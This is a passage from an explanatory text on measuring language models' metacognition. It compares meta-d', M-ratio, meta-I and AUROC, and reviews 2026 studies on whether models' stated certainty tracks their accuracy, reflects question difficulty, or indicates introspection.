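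The ratio meta-d'/d', or *M-ratio*, compares the evidence behind the agent's reports with the evidence behind its answers. In the example it is about 0.67. A ratio of 1 means the agent's reports are based on all the evidence it had for its answers. According to Fleming and Lau, a ratio of 0.7 means 30% of that evidence is lost before the report. The ratio can exceed 1 if the agent gets more information after answering, for example by noticing a mistake.

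A tester doesn't need this correction just to find out whether one agent's reports carry any information about the accuracy of its answers, since an AUROC clearly above 0.5 is enough. The correction matters when comparing agents or tasks, and when measuring how close an agent comes to the best it could do.

### Two papers on the same problem

Two papers from March 2026 dealt with this problem in different ways. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied meta-d' to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been removed from it. After each judgment, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

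The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. All the models' ratings tracked their accuracy, but none used all the available evidence. When the models did the same task, AUROC mostly ranked them in the same order as the M-ratio, but the two measures diverged across tasks. The M-ratios of GPT-5 and DeepSeek did not differ significantly from task to task, while their AUROCs rose and fell with d'. Mistral had a higher M-ratio on speech and writing than DeepSeek had on positive and negative sentences, but a lower AUROC, because it was less good at its task. By the standard of the M-ratio, a tester using AUROC alone would have picked the wrong model as the one whose ratings better tracked its accuracy.

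Servajean and Servajean make no claim about whether the models really monitor themselves or merely mimic people, and a high M-ratio cannot settle it.

The other paper, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), looks at open factual questions, where meta-d' is hard to apply. When a model names the capital of a country, it doesn't choose between two options, so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate from which to calculate d'. Treating "right" and "wrong" as the two options doesn't solve this, because d' and meta-d' then both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, and their ratio (the M-ratio) is close to 1 for any agent. Cacioli used the M-ratio in an earlier version of the paper but dropped it for this reason. Servajean and Servajean also note that open questions may violate the assumptions behind meta-d'.

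Cacioli instead uses *meta-I*, which Dayan introduced. It measures, in bits, how much learning an agent's stated certainty reduces our uncertainty about whether its answer is right. This quantity is the mutual information between certainty and correctness. The outcome of a fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the correctness of an agent that is always right has 0 bits.

D is right 70% of the time, which leaves us 0.88 bits uncertain about whether any one answer is right. Once we know whether D stated 95% or 80%, we are on average 0.69 bits uncertain. The difference, 0.19 bits, is D's meta-I. Cacioli divides this by the original uncertainty to get 0.22, which means that D's reports remove about 22% of our uncertainty about whether its answers are right, while C's reports remove none.

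Cacioli applied this ratio to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 224,000 answers to trivia and search-engine questions. The study used token-probability confidence, which testers compute from the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answer, without asking the model how confident it is. The results therefore don't describe the models' stated certainty, although the same formula works for that too. On the trivia questions, the ratio ranged from 0.151 for Gemma-2 to 0.300 for the base version of Llama 3.

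The first two versions of the paper reported that the least accurate model had the most informative confidence and the most accurate model the least. This pattern came largely from marking errors. The marking program often rejected correct answers that appeared in a longer sentence, and Mistral wrote long sentences. When Cacioli corrected the marking in July 2026, Mistral's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and the model fell from first to third out of four on the information ratio. The correlation between accuracy rank and information rank weakened from −1 to −0.8 on the trivia questions and disappeared on the others. A manual check after the correction found that 18.4% of the answers still marked wrong were right.

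Meta-d' therefore suits two-choice tasks with questions of similar difficulty and thousands of answers. Meta-I works with any kind of question, but it ignores direction. If D had swapped its 80% and 95% ratings, its meta-I would be the same, while its AUROC would fall to 0.24. Cacioli's ratio also doesn't remove the effect of skill the way the M-ratio is meant to. An agent guessing at random on a two-choice task would score 0 however well it judged itself. Dayan proposes a second ratio, which divides meta-I by the value for an ideal rater with the same d', but this also requires a task for which d' exists. In Cacioli's data the information ratio and AUROC ranked the four models identically, so for open questions a tester can reasonably report AUROC and compare only agents with similar accuracy.

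The M-ratio does not fully correct for task performance either. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large sets of human data. All 17 fell when Rahnev made the confidence ratings less accurate, as valid measures should. But many depended strongly on task performance, and none had every desirable property.

### Why the agent has to make mistakes

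Strong models can make too few mistakes to measure their discrimination. For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 short descriptions of imaginary patients whose symptoms pointed to Alzheimer-type decline or to cognitive problems caused by depression. Five models were given each description in three versions of the prompt, and each time they chose a diagnosis and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Nine descriptions were deliberately ambiguous and had no right answer. The other 36 gave 108 forced-choice trials for each model.

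GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.919, and GPT-5-nano had an AUROC of 0.644. AUROC is undefined for GPT-5.5 because it got all 108 trials right, leaving no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. This is a *ceiling effect*, meaning the task was too easy to show whether GPT-5.5 would have been less confident when wrong. Its confidence did vary with the strength of the evidence in the descriptions, so it wasn't simply repeating a number.

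ECE is still defined when a model gets every case right, but it can mislead. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes but stated 78.6% certainty on average, which implies an ECE of about 0.21, slightly worse than D's. Nazzal concludes that testing stronger models requires harder cases, close to the boundary between the two diagnoses.

GPT-5's score of 0.919 is less reliable than it looks because the model made only six errors in 108 trials (94.4% accuracy), fewer than the nine DeepSeek made on Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions. A single error could move GPT-5's score by about 0.17. GPT-5-nano made 31 errors, so one could move its score by only about 0.03.

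The trials were also not independent, because each description appeared three times. GPT-4.1-nano, the model Nazzal studied in most detail, made seven errors, all in two of the experimental conditions. Each condition contained only three descriptions, so the seven errors came from at most six imaginary patients. The model's AUROC was 0.876, but its M-ratio was only 0.31. The low M-ratio could mean its reports left out most of the available evidence, but Nazzal treats the measure as exploratory because there were few trials and many perfect scores.

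### Confidence intervals by resampling

A score from a limited number of questions should come with a confidence interval, a range that shows how much the score might have differed with another sample of similar questions. The usual way to compute it is the *bootstrap*. The tester draws answers at random from the agent's results, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some answers will appear more than once and others not at all. The tester computes the AUROC of this sample, repeats the process perhaps 2,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

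This range runs from about 0.39 to 1.00 for D, so its ten answers are far too few to show that it does better than chance, even with a score of 0.76. About 3% of the samples contain no wrong answers, so they have no AUROC.

More questions narrow the interval mainly by producing more errors. If D kept the same habits over 100 questions, with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, the interval would shrink to about 0.67 to 0.86. If D kept those habits on easier questions and made only 30 errors in 1,000, the interval would be about 0.68 to 0.85, so the extra 900 right answers would barely narrow it. With 300 errors in 1,000 questions, it would be about 0.73 to 0.79.

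The resampling should follow the way the tester collected the answers. If each question appears in three wordings, as in Nazzal's study, the tester should draw whole questions and keep their three answers together. Otherwise three versions of one mistake count as three separate pieces of evidence, and the interval comes out too narrow. When two scores come from the same answers, the tester should compute both scores, and the difference between them, on each resample. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) does this to compare stated confidence with token-probability confidence. A sample that happens to contain many hard questions affects both scores, so much of the random variation cancels out of the difference.

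Meta-I can't be negative, and any chance association between certainty and correctness counts as information, so even an agent whose reports are random will usually score above zero. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the confidence values among the answers 2,000 times, which breaks any real connection, and subtracting the average score of the shuffled data from the original score.

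## What a correlation with accuracy rules out

Suppose the bootstrap interval for an agent's AUROC lies well above 0.5. The agent states more certainty when it is right than when it is wrong, and luck is a poor explanation. People who treat this as evidence against imitation reason roughly as follows:

1. If the agent's expressions of certainty were only a manner of speaking copied from people, they would not vary with the agent's own successes.
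2. They do vary with its successes.
3. So something besides a manner of speaking affects them.

The argument works if "a manner of speaking" means a habit that the agent applies regardless of the question, such as adding "I'm fairly sure" to six answers in ten. It is weaker if the phrase also covers people's habits about *when* to hedge. People hedge more on obscure topics, where language models also make more mistakes. An agent that copied this habit would state less certainty when it was wrong, even if it had no internal estimate of how likely it was to be right.

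Still, fluency alone doesn't make a model's self-reports correlate with its behaviour, so a certainty report that does track success needs some other explanation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own traits with people's ratings of the models' behaviour and found an average correlation of 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. Human raters saw stable differences in how cautious the models were, but the models' own reports of their caution correlated with those ratings at −0.14.

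### How strongly the result counts

If an agent has a fixed manner of speaking, its expressions of certainty can still correlate with its accuracy by luck, so we should compare how probable its record is with and without a fixed manner. Agent A said "I'm fairly sure" after 54 of its 70 right answers and 6 of its 30 wrong ones. If A has a fixed manner and says the phrase with a probability of 60% whether it is right or wrong, the probability of this exact record is 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰. If something instead makes A say it with a probability of 80% after a right answer and 20% after a wrong one, the probability of the record is 0.8⁷⁸ × 0.2²², about two million times as high.

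By Bayes' rule, we multiply our earlier odds by this ratio. Someone who began by thinking the fixed manner a thousand times as likely as the alternative should now think the alternative about two thousand times as likely. For agent B, who said the phrase equally often after right and wrong answers, the same calculation strongly favours the fixed manner. The figures assume that the answers are independent and correctly marked, but even if that is not quite true, A's record is very hard to reconcile with a fixed manner.

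But the ratio only compares the two hypotheses we put into it. "80% after a right answer and 20% after a wrong one" describes a pattern but not what produces it. If two explanations predict the same pattern, the ratio between them is 1 however many questions we add, so A's record gives us no reason to prefer either.

A high AUROC also doesn't rule out that manner has some influence on stated certainty. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered questions in assigned roles, such as an expert, a layman, or a person of a particular race, gender or age. Their stated confidence shifted in line with stereotypes while their accuracy stayed the same. An agent's general level of certainty could therefore come from the role it is playing, even if something else makes it more certain of some answers than others. AUROC wouldn't show this effect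 of the role, because it measures only how certainty differs between answers.

### Four places a report could come from

A certainty report could have at least four sources, and a real agent might draw on several of them.

- **A fixed manner of speaking.** The agent hedges as often as people do, without regard to the question.
- **A copied human sense of difficulty.** The agent has learned which questions people find hard and states less certainty on those.
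- **Learned knowledge of what such models get wrong.** Early language models often said that "strawberry" contains two r's. As Gilestro (2026), in *The Mimicry Trap*, explains, this is partly because they process text in chunks of several letters and can't directly see how often each letter occurs. A newer model could have read about this mistake and learned to be cautious about counting letters.
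- **An own-state signal.** Something in the agent's processing of this particular question indicates whether it is likely to be right.

| Source | All questions together | Questions that look equally hard | Questions that are easy for people but hard for models | Two agents that know different things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed manner | Certainty unrelated to success | Unrelated | Certainty doesn't drop | Differences unrelated to what each knows |
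| Copied sense of difficulty | Higher when right | Unrelated | Certainty stays high | Both are surest about the same questions |
| Knowledge of models' mistakes | Higher when right | Unrelated, if they also look equally hard to an expert on models | Certainty drops | Both are surest about the same questions, if they are similar models |
| Own-state signal | Higher when right | Higher when right | Certainty drops if the agent's processing registers the problem | Each is surer where it is itself right |

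The basic test covers only the column for all questions together. In that column, the prediction for the fixed manner differs from those for the other three sources, so the correlation is evidence against only the fixed manner.

### Passing on looks alone

This example shows how well an agent can score without any signal about its own state. Suppose agent E answers 100 questions. Fifty look easy, and E gets 45 of them (90%) right. The other fifty look hard, and E gets 15 (30%) right. E says "90%" whenever a question looks easy and "30%" whenever it looks hard, using no other information.

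E is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, because its "90%" answers are right 90% of the time and its "30%" answers are right 30% of the time. Its 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones make 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs, the right answer came from the easy group and the wrong one from the hard group, so the right answer has the higher stated certainty. In 45 × 5 + 15 × 35 = 750 pairs, both answers came from the same group, so they tie, and each tie counts as half. In the remaining 15 × 5 = 75 pairs, the right answer has a stated certainty of 30% and the wrong one 90%. The AUROC is therefore (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.8125.

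Within either group, E always states the same number, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. If E answered two questions that looked equally hard and got only one right, its stated certainty would not help us tell which.

A wider gap in difficulty gives a higher score. If E were right on 98% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones, and stated those figures, its AUROC would be 0.94. Meyer and colleagues ask whether a model's stated confidence is more than "calibrated rhetoric", and their similarly high AUROCs on trivia questions show that the numbers carry information. But an agent that judged only how hard each question looked could score about as well on a suitable set of questions. When they checked 100 separate claims in biographies, stated confidence was only modestly higher for claims that sources supported than for claims that sources contradicted. Claims in a biography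 may differ less in apparent difficulty than trivia questions do, which would explain the weaker result, but a small exploratory check can't establish that.

An agent with an own-state signal would have an AUROC above 0.5 within the groups. Suppose another agent gets the same 15 hard questions right as E, but says "fairly sure" after 12 of those answers and after only 7 of its 35 wrong ones. Its AUROC on the hard questions is 0.80. This result isn't conclusive, because the agent may be responding to differences between the questions that the tester missed when sorting them. Experiments with outside predictors deal with that problem more thoroughly than sorting by hand.

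### Gilestro's argument and the result behind it

Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, criticises what he calls the mimicry trap, in which someone already committed to the view that a certain kind of entity lacks an ability sees behaviour that would normally be evidence of that ability and reclassifies it as imitation. He thinks several kinds of evidence, including calibrated self-assessment, make "mere mimicry" harder to believe of language models. He accepts that any particular result might have other explanations, such as sensitivity to the prompt, tricks that work only for one question format, or test material leaking into the training data. But he argues that the more such results hold up across larger models, changed conditions and unfamiliar tasks, the heavier the burden on anyone who still calls them imitation.

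That list should also include question difficulty, as agent E shows. E could keep its score under every prompt and format, even on unpublished questions. Performance on new tasks would be stronger evidence, but only if difficulty on those tasks looked different from what E had learned to recognise.

Gilestro's evidence for calibrated self-assessment comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They studied models of up to 52 billion parameters and, in one set of experiments, measured P(True) for the models' own answers. When the largest model gave an answer a P(True) above 0.5, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general. But Kadavath and colleagues point out that the model is judging a claim about the world. In their setup, it could not tell whether it or someone else had written the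 answer.

They then tried to measure something closer to self-knowledge, the probability that the model knows the answer before it proposes one, which they called P(IK), for "I know". The model generated 30 answers to each trivia question, and they trained an extra output on the model to predict the share that were right. P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Its AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage, without P(IK) training on any of those tasks. The arithmetic score may be so high because the difficulty of a sum is easy to see from the size of its numbers.

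Kadavath and colleagues raise the problem of difficulty themselves. In a footnote, they say that the model could be learning how hard a question is in general and not whether it knows the answer. To separate the two, they took a pair of equally large models that had learned from different text, and looked at questions that only one of them got right:

| | Questions only the first model got right (650) | Questions only the second model got right (826) |
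|---|---|---|
| First model's average P(IK) | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Second model's average P(IK) | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) values to the questions it got right itself. If P(IK) reflected only general difficulty, the two models should have agreed about which set was easier, so P(IK) contains some information about the particular model. The difference is only about six percentage points, and a second comparison gave mixed results. In that comparison, each model was trained to predict the other's successes as well as its own. The second model predicted its own successes better than the first model did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but the two models predicted the first model's successes equally well.

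Even the six points might not come from an own-state signal. Each model had trained on its own record, so it could have learned which topics it was good at and recognised those topics in new questions. That is knowledge about itself in one sense, but an outsider with the same record could learn and apply it just as well.

In another of their results, P(IK) changed while the question stayed the same. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model had a P(IK) of 18%. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, which improved the model's chance of answering it, P(IK) rose to 78%. Anyone who saw the article would also have raised their estimate of the model's chances, so this result isn't the better evidence it first appears to be.

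The study supports Gilestro against the view that a model's confidence carries no information about its success. It gives much weaker support to the idea that the model uses information about its own state. It tested internal probabilities and a specially trained output rather than a model's ordinary remarks about how sure it is. Kadavath and colleagues add that their analysis can't separate the truth from what people say.

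Gilestro reasonably asks sceptics to name, in advance, a measurable result that would change their minds and that would count equally for a person or an animal. He objects to sceptics who say that a system lacks some "real" understanding but allow that having it would make no observable difference. Someone who doubts that an agent has an own-state signal can meet this challenge, because such a signal would predict success among questions that look equally hard, and a copied sense of difficulty would not.

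### Does the state cause the report?

Philosophers have discussed a similar gap in work on introspection. Comșa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. They don't count a model's account of how it wrote a poem about elephants as introspective, because there is probably no such link. The model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it couldn't do.

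Agent E fails this test too. A question's difficulty makes E both likely to get it wrong and likely to say "30%". E's certainty and success are therefore correlated through a common cause, and no state that indicates E's chances on the particular question affects the report. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't satisfy even the lightweight definition.

Comșa and Shanahan accept the case involving temperature, the setting that controls randomness. They had Gemini write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote a plain fact about elephants' size and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote of "relentless hordes" and love "hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high". The setting affected the report through the sentence. They suggest that a model could assess its own uncertainty similarly by privately generating several answers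 and checking how far they agree.

Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, thinks this falls short of introspection. A person could write a paragraph about elephants, reread it, and conclude from its confused style that they must have been anxious. They would be interpreting their behaviour, and could interpret a stranger's paragraph the same way. Zakharova holds that people who introspect can be wrong about what they feel but can't wonder whether they are the one feeling it. When a model infers a high temperature setting from a text, it is always an open question whether that setting is its own.

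In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) turn this kind of objection into a measurable condition. They count a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about the system's internal states than an outsider could get with equal or less computation. In their experiments, models were no better at inferring their own temperature than that of other models. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) concludes that the temperature reports rely on surface cues that anyone could use.

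A certainty report could meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. Suppose an agent is unsure of an answer, words it hesitantly, rereads it and says "40%". Its internal state helped produce the report, so the report isn't mimicry in the sense of merely resembling what people say. But anyone who read the hesitant answer could also have said "40%". Similarly, if an agent compares several of its own answers, an outsider who could question it repeatedly could make the same comparison with the same effort. To reject mimicry, we need evidence that the agent's state affects its report, and to claim privileged self-knowledge, we also need evidence that the agent does better than an outsider.

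Zakharova also argues that introspection requires a subject that persists over time, and that current models have only a record of the conversation to connect one step with the next. If she is right, even an agent with a perfect signal about its own state would be monitoring itself without introspecting, so no score could answer her objection. The objection affects what we should call the ability, but it doesn't make the agent's stated certainty less informative.

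### Agents trained to report their certainty

If a developer rewards an agent for stating its certainty accurately, the test may seem to prove nothing, because the agent has learned to pass it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) provides an example.

They asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. The model earned one point for answering correctly and another if its yes or no matched whether it had answered correctly. The point for correct answers kept a model from getting full marks by answering wrongly on purpose and always saying no. To train the model, they made many copies of it with small random changes, scored each copy, and moved the model towards the changes that had scored best.

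Park and colleagues measured the effect of the training by computing d' from the models' replies about whether they knew the answer. The hit rate was the share of correctly answered questions on which the model replied yes, and the false-alarm rate was the same share for wrongly answered questions. For Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, d' rose from 0.29 to 1.02 after training, slightly above GPT 5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), neither of which had this training. The AUROC, computed from the probabilities that the models assigned to "Yes" and "No", was about 0.75 after training for all three sizes of Qwen2.5 tested.

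Agent E scores 0.8125 using only the surface features of the questions, so an AUROC of 0.75 can't show that the trained models were using an own-state signal. The reward doesn't favour such a signal either, because a correct "yes" earns the same reward whether the model recognised an easy topic or registered how well it remembered the answer. Training makes a correlation with accuracy more likely under several of the possible sources of an agent's reports, so we learn less about the source when a trained agent passes the test.

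Training an agent to report its certainty accurately doesn't necessarily make its reports worse or more imitative. If anything, rewarding accuracy makes resemblance to human speech a less complete explanation of them. Binder and colleagues argue that a self-report should depend on knowledge of internal states and not on what the training data imply, and they used fine-tuning to produce what they regard as introspection. It matters whether training taught the agent a set of answers or a way of finding them, and we can test this with questions on which the learned answers wouldn't help.

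In one of several such checks, Park and colleagues used a prompt that was not used in training and that told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The 3B model's choice to answer or decline matched its correctness 78% of the time, up from 60%. This suggests that the model had learned more than how to respond to one form of question, but a sense of which questions are difficult would also carry over to a new prompt.

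Their check with invented facts is stronger. They trained the smallest Qwen model on half of a set of questions and answers about events that never happened, which raised its accuracy on such questions from about 1% to 52%. Its reports about what it knew were still poor, with a d' of 0.20. They then gave it the reward training on real trivia questions only. Its d' on the invented events rose to 0.65, although it had never practised saying whether it knew anything about them.

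A human sense of which facts are famous couldn't have helped with events that nobody had heard of, so this result is the study's best evidence for an own-state signal, though the effect is moderate and comes from one small model. Some of the invented questions may still have been easier to guess than others. The model may also have recognised questions from training without retrieving their answers. That recognition would be information about the model's own history that an outsider who saw only the question wouldn't have, but it is cruder than registering how strong the evidence for an answer is.

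In connection with states such as suffering, Perez and Long also discuss the worry that training a system to report a state might create the state we wanted to detect. For certainty, this would be harmless. If training gives an agent a state that tracks its chances of success, its later reports of that state are accurate, though they aren't evidence of what the agent was like before training. Comșa and Shanahan raise a more practical objection, that such training could leave us with a "mysterious" ability to answer correctly and no idea which internal states the answers depend on. Experiments that alter the internal states could help identify which ones matter.

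### People learn these words too

A defender of AI systems might reply that people also learn to say "I'm fairly sure" from others, and nobody objects. Gilestro makes this point about learning in general. We don't ask mathematicians to prove that they never saw a similar problem while studying, because seeing such problems is how people learn to do mathematics. He accepts that testers should check for memorised questions, but rejects the idea that learning from human material disqualifies a system from the start.

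The test for mimicry concerns what makes an agent express certainty on one occasion and not another. The agent copied the words it uses, as a child copies "blicket" from an adult, but that doesn't settle whether its use of them is mimicry.

A correlation between confidence and accuracy needs the same further checks in a person as in agent E. As Park and colleagues note, people sometimes report low confidence because a question looks hard, whatever they know. Some philosophers go further and argue that people work out their own states of mind in much the same way as they work out other people's. If a person had E's record, we should conclude that they were a good judge of difficulty. We would have no evidence that they could tell what they knew, and we have none for E on the basis of that record either.

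### Why a pass is not evidence of consciousness

Agent E also shows that passing the test is little evidence of consciousness. A short program that sorted questions into easy and hard and printed one number for each group would get the same score, and nobody would take that as evidence that it was conscious.

A signal about the agent's own state would be a more interesting discovery, but it could be just as mechanical. Zakharova observes that many systems monitor their own states and adjust what they do, though they clearly don't introspect. Comșa and Shanahan are more willing to speak of introspection in language models, but they don't claim that any experience accompanies it. Gilestro, who argues hardest against dismissing language models as mimics, restricts his case to intelligence and leaves consciousness open.

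## Certainty reports that sound plausible and fail

Many real agents do worse than agent E, even though their replies sound just as reasonable. Comparing their stated certainty with the answer key reveals several kinds of failure.

In the widest survey so far, the *Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli tested 33 models from eight families in March and April 2026. The models answered 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small open model from Google, to 0.806 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Nineteen models scored above 0.7. Even the best score is no higher than agent E's, which was based only on how hard the questions looked.

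Some of these scores rest on much less data than others. Twelve runs stopped early because the testing platform timed out. Only 518 answers remain for GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, because the others had missing scores, which a program had at first filled in with 50. The share of missing scores differed between subjects, so the remaining answers don't represent the whole test. The newest models in the atlas are Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and its figures may not hold for later ones.

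### The same high number on nearly every answer

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) asked Gemma 3 4B 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum certainty on 97.7% of them and got 57.2% right. Its stated certainty barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.554, where 0.5 is chance), because it mostly gave both the same few confidence scores.

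Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, found the same pattern in Gemini 2.5 Flash on 12 short factual questions. The model gave its certainty as 100 on eleven and 95 on the other, but the scoring program marked only eight answers right. One of the answers it rejected was a correct list of Nobel laureates, because the model had included a middle initial. On a different set of 24 questions, the same model's certainty did track its accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.55. There the model had to give numerical answers, such as how many subway stations New York has, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. The sets are tiny, and we can't tell whether the scale or the kind of question made the difference. But a model that reports nearly the same certainty throughout one test may not do so in another.

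The atlas supports this on a larger scale. Twenty of its models had also taken a test in which they chose to keep or withdraw each answer. How well those choices separated right answers from wrong ones did not predict a model's AUROC on MMLU (the rank correlation was 0.00). Gemma 3 12B passed Cacioli's validity check on the keep-or-withdraw test, but its stated percentages had an AUROC of only 0.505. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers, which made its choices useless, yet its percentages had an AUROC of 0.769. Someone who finds no relationship between certainty and accuracy should report which request and which questions produced that result, and not conclude that the model has no usable sense of its chances.

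### Overconfidence with some discrimination left

More often, an agent overstates its certainty but reports slightly more of it when it is right. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* counts a confidence score of 8 or more as high. GPT-4o gave high scores to 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. The difference is statistically significant but nearly useless. If we reduce the scores to "high" and "not high", the AUROC is 0.53, and a reader who checked every answer scored below 8 would have caught only four of the 71 mistakes. Gemini 2.0 Pro gave high scores to 30 of its 32 wrong answers. The exact scores might separate right answers from wrong ones better than this cut-off does.

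*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* reports similarly small differences for twelve older models, whose stated confidence averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o had the largest gaps in confidence between right and wrong answers, and both were underconfident. GPT-4o answered 73.8% of the questions correctly but stated 63% confidence on average. GPT-4 answered 66% correctly but stated 84.1%, and its confidence barely differed between right and wrong answers.

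Overconfidence also depends on how hard the questions are. If an agent's certainty changes little with difficulty, harder questions will lower its accuracy more than its certainty, and it will look overconfident. The same agent may look underconfident on easy questions. Before blaming the agent, a tester should check whether the gap between certainty and accuracy shrinks on easier questions.

An agent's AUROC can improve greatly while the agent stays almost as sure of its mistakes. AUROC on MMLU rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. Cacioli looked at 321 questions that the older model had got wrong while stating a certainty of at least 70. The newer model got 82.6% of them right, but on the rest its certainty was on average only 2.7 points lower than the older model's, a drop that chance could explain. It also got 32 questions wrong that the older model had got right,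 and its stated certainty on those averaged 90.8. Most of the improvement in AUROC thus came from the newer model making fewer confident mistakes.

From Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, by contrast, AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798, and the newer model's stated certainty was 7.9 points lower on the questions both models got wrong. This is better evidence that the reports themselves improved. Testers comparing two versions of an agent should therefore look at the questions both got wrong as well as the overall scores.

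### A good average with one bad subject

An agent can also have an overall AUROC above chance even though its certainty is uninformative in one subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC was 0.712 on MMLU as a whole. It was 0.889 on applied and professional questions, which include law, medicine and accounting, but 0.485 on natural science, slightly below chance.

This is a striking gap, but the natural-science score rests on seven errors in 171 questions. We would see this score if all seven wrong answers, and all but five of the 164 right ones, carried the same top number. The narrow bootstrap interval, about 0.47 to 0.50, may overstate the result's precision, because if the seven errors all carry the same number, resampling them can't show what an eighth might look like. A model that lowered its certainty on a third of its mistakes would still make seven confident ones in a row about 6% of the time.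 This score is also the second-lowest of the 198 in the atlas (33 models in six subject groups), so bad luck probably played some part in it.

GPT-5.4 is a better-supported example. It scored 0.649 overall, with 0.818 on applied questions (interval 0.74 to 0.89) and 0.539 on formal reasoning, which includes mathematics (interval 0.45 to 0.63). The two intervals do not overlap. It made 29 errors on the applied questions and 41 on formal reasoning.

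Stronger models often make too few errors for comparisons of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 made 74 errors in 1,500 questions, only eight of them in the humanities, where its interval runs from 0.42 to 0.94. GPT-oss-120B made two errors on its 99 scored questions in formal reasoning, where its interval runs from 0.13 to 0.92. In the atlas, 28 of the 198 scores rest on fewer than ten errors.

The pattern across all the models is more reliable. The average AUROC was 0.750 on applied questions, 0.662 on natural science and 0.655 on formal reasoning, and applied questions scored highest in all 500 resamples. Models also got applied questions wrong most often, so the ordering doesn't just reflect which subjects were easy. Cacioli suggests that an applied question usually depends on a specific fact, which the model either retrieves or doesn't, while plausible steps can lead to a wrong answer on a formal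 problem. This explanation is a guess, since the study did not examine the internal workings of any model.

Profiles of individual models are much less stable. When Cacioli randomly split each model's questions into halves, the median correlation between the patterns of strong and weak subjects in the two halves was only 0.16. The atlas is therefore not a reliable guide to a particular model's weak subjects. Someone who wants to use an agent for chemistry needs to test it on chemistry, with enough questions to produce a few dozen errors.

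### When certainty runs backwards

If stated certainty were higher for wrong answers than for right ones, it would be worse than uninformative, because readers would check the wrong answers least. In the study of clinical questions, average stated certainty was slightly higher for wrong answers in four of the twelve models. The largest gap was two points, for Qwen2-7B (76.4% when wrong and 74.4% when right), which is close to no relationship between certainty and correctness.

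*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports a far stronger reversal. Mason and Anand asked four small open models, from the OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral families, how confident they were in their answers. The scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.36, far below chance. They conclude that models are most confident when they are making things up.

Some of the prompts asked for common facts or for true but implausible ones, such as the shape of wombat droppings. Others asked about things that don't exist, such as a syndrome with a made-up name or an invented treaty, or about things nobody could know, such as what is in the next room. Certainty was highest for the made-up things that sounded plausible. The right reply to such a prompt is to decline or to point out that the thing doesn't exist, whereas the basic test uses only questions that have answers.

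This affects what the scores mean. Mason and Anand don't describe how they scored stated certainty, but they scored their other signals by how well these separated answerable prompts from unanswerable ones. Suppose they did the same here, and an agent F gets 100 prompts of each kind. F states 80% certainty on every answerable prompt and gets 90 of them right. On 70 of the unanswerable prompts, it says with 95% certainty that no such thing exists. On the other 30, it invents an answer and states 60%. If we pair each answerable prompt with each unanswerable one, the answerable prompt gets the higher certainty in only 30% of pairs, so F scores 0.30, within the range that Mason and Anand report. But F's certainty separates its right replies from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93, counting the 70 rejections as right.

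Real models may do worse than F, but they also gave many correct rejections in Mason and Anand's main experiment, which tested all four models on 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable prompts. Overall, 75.8% of the 800 replies were right. Even if the models got every answerable prompt right, about 206 of the 400 replies to unanswerable prompts must also have been right. A score that treats all 400 of these as fabrications would count many good replies against the models.

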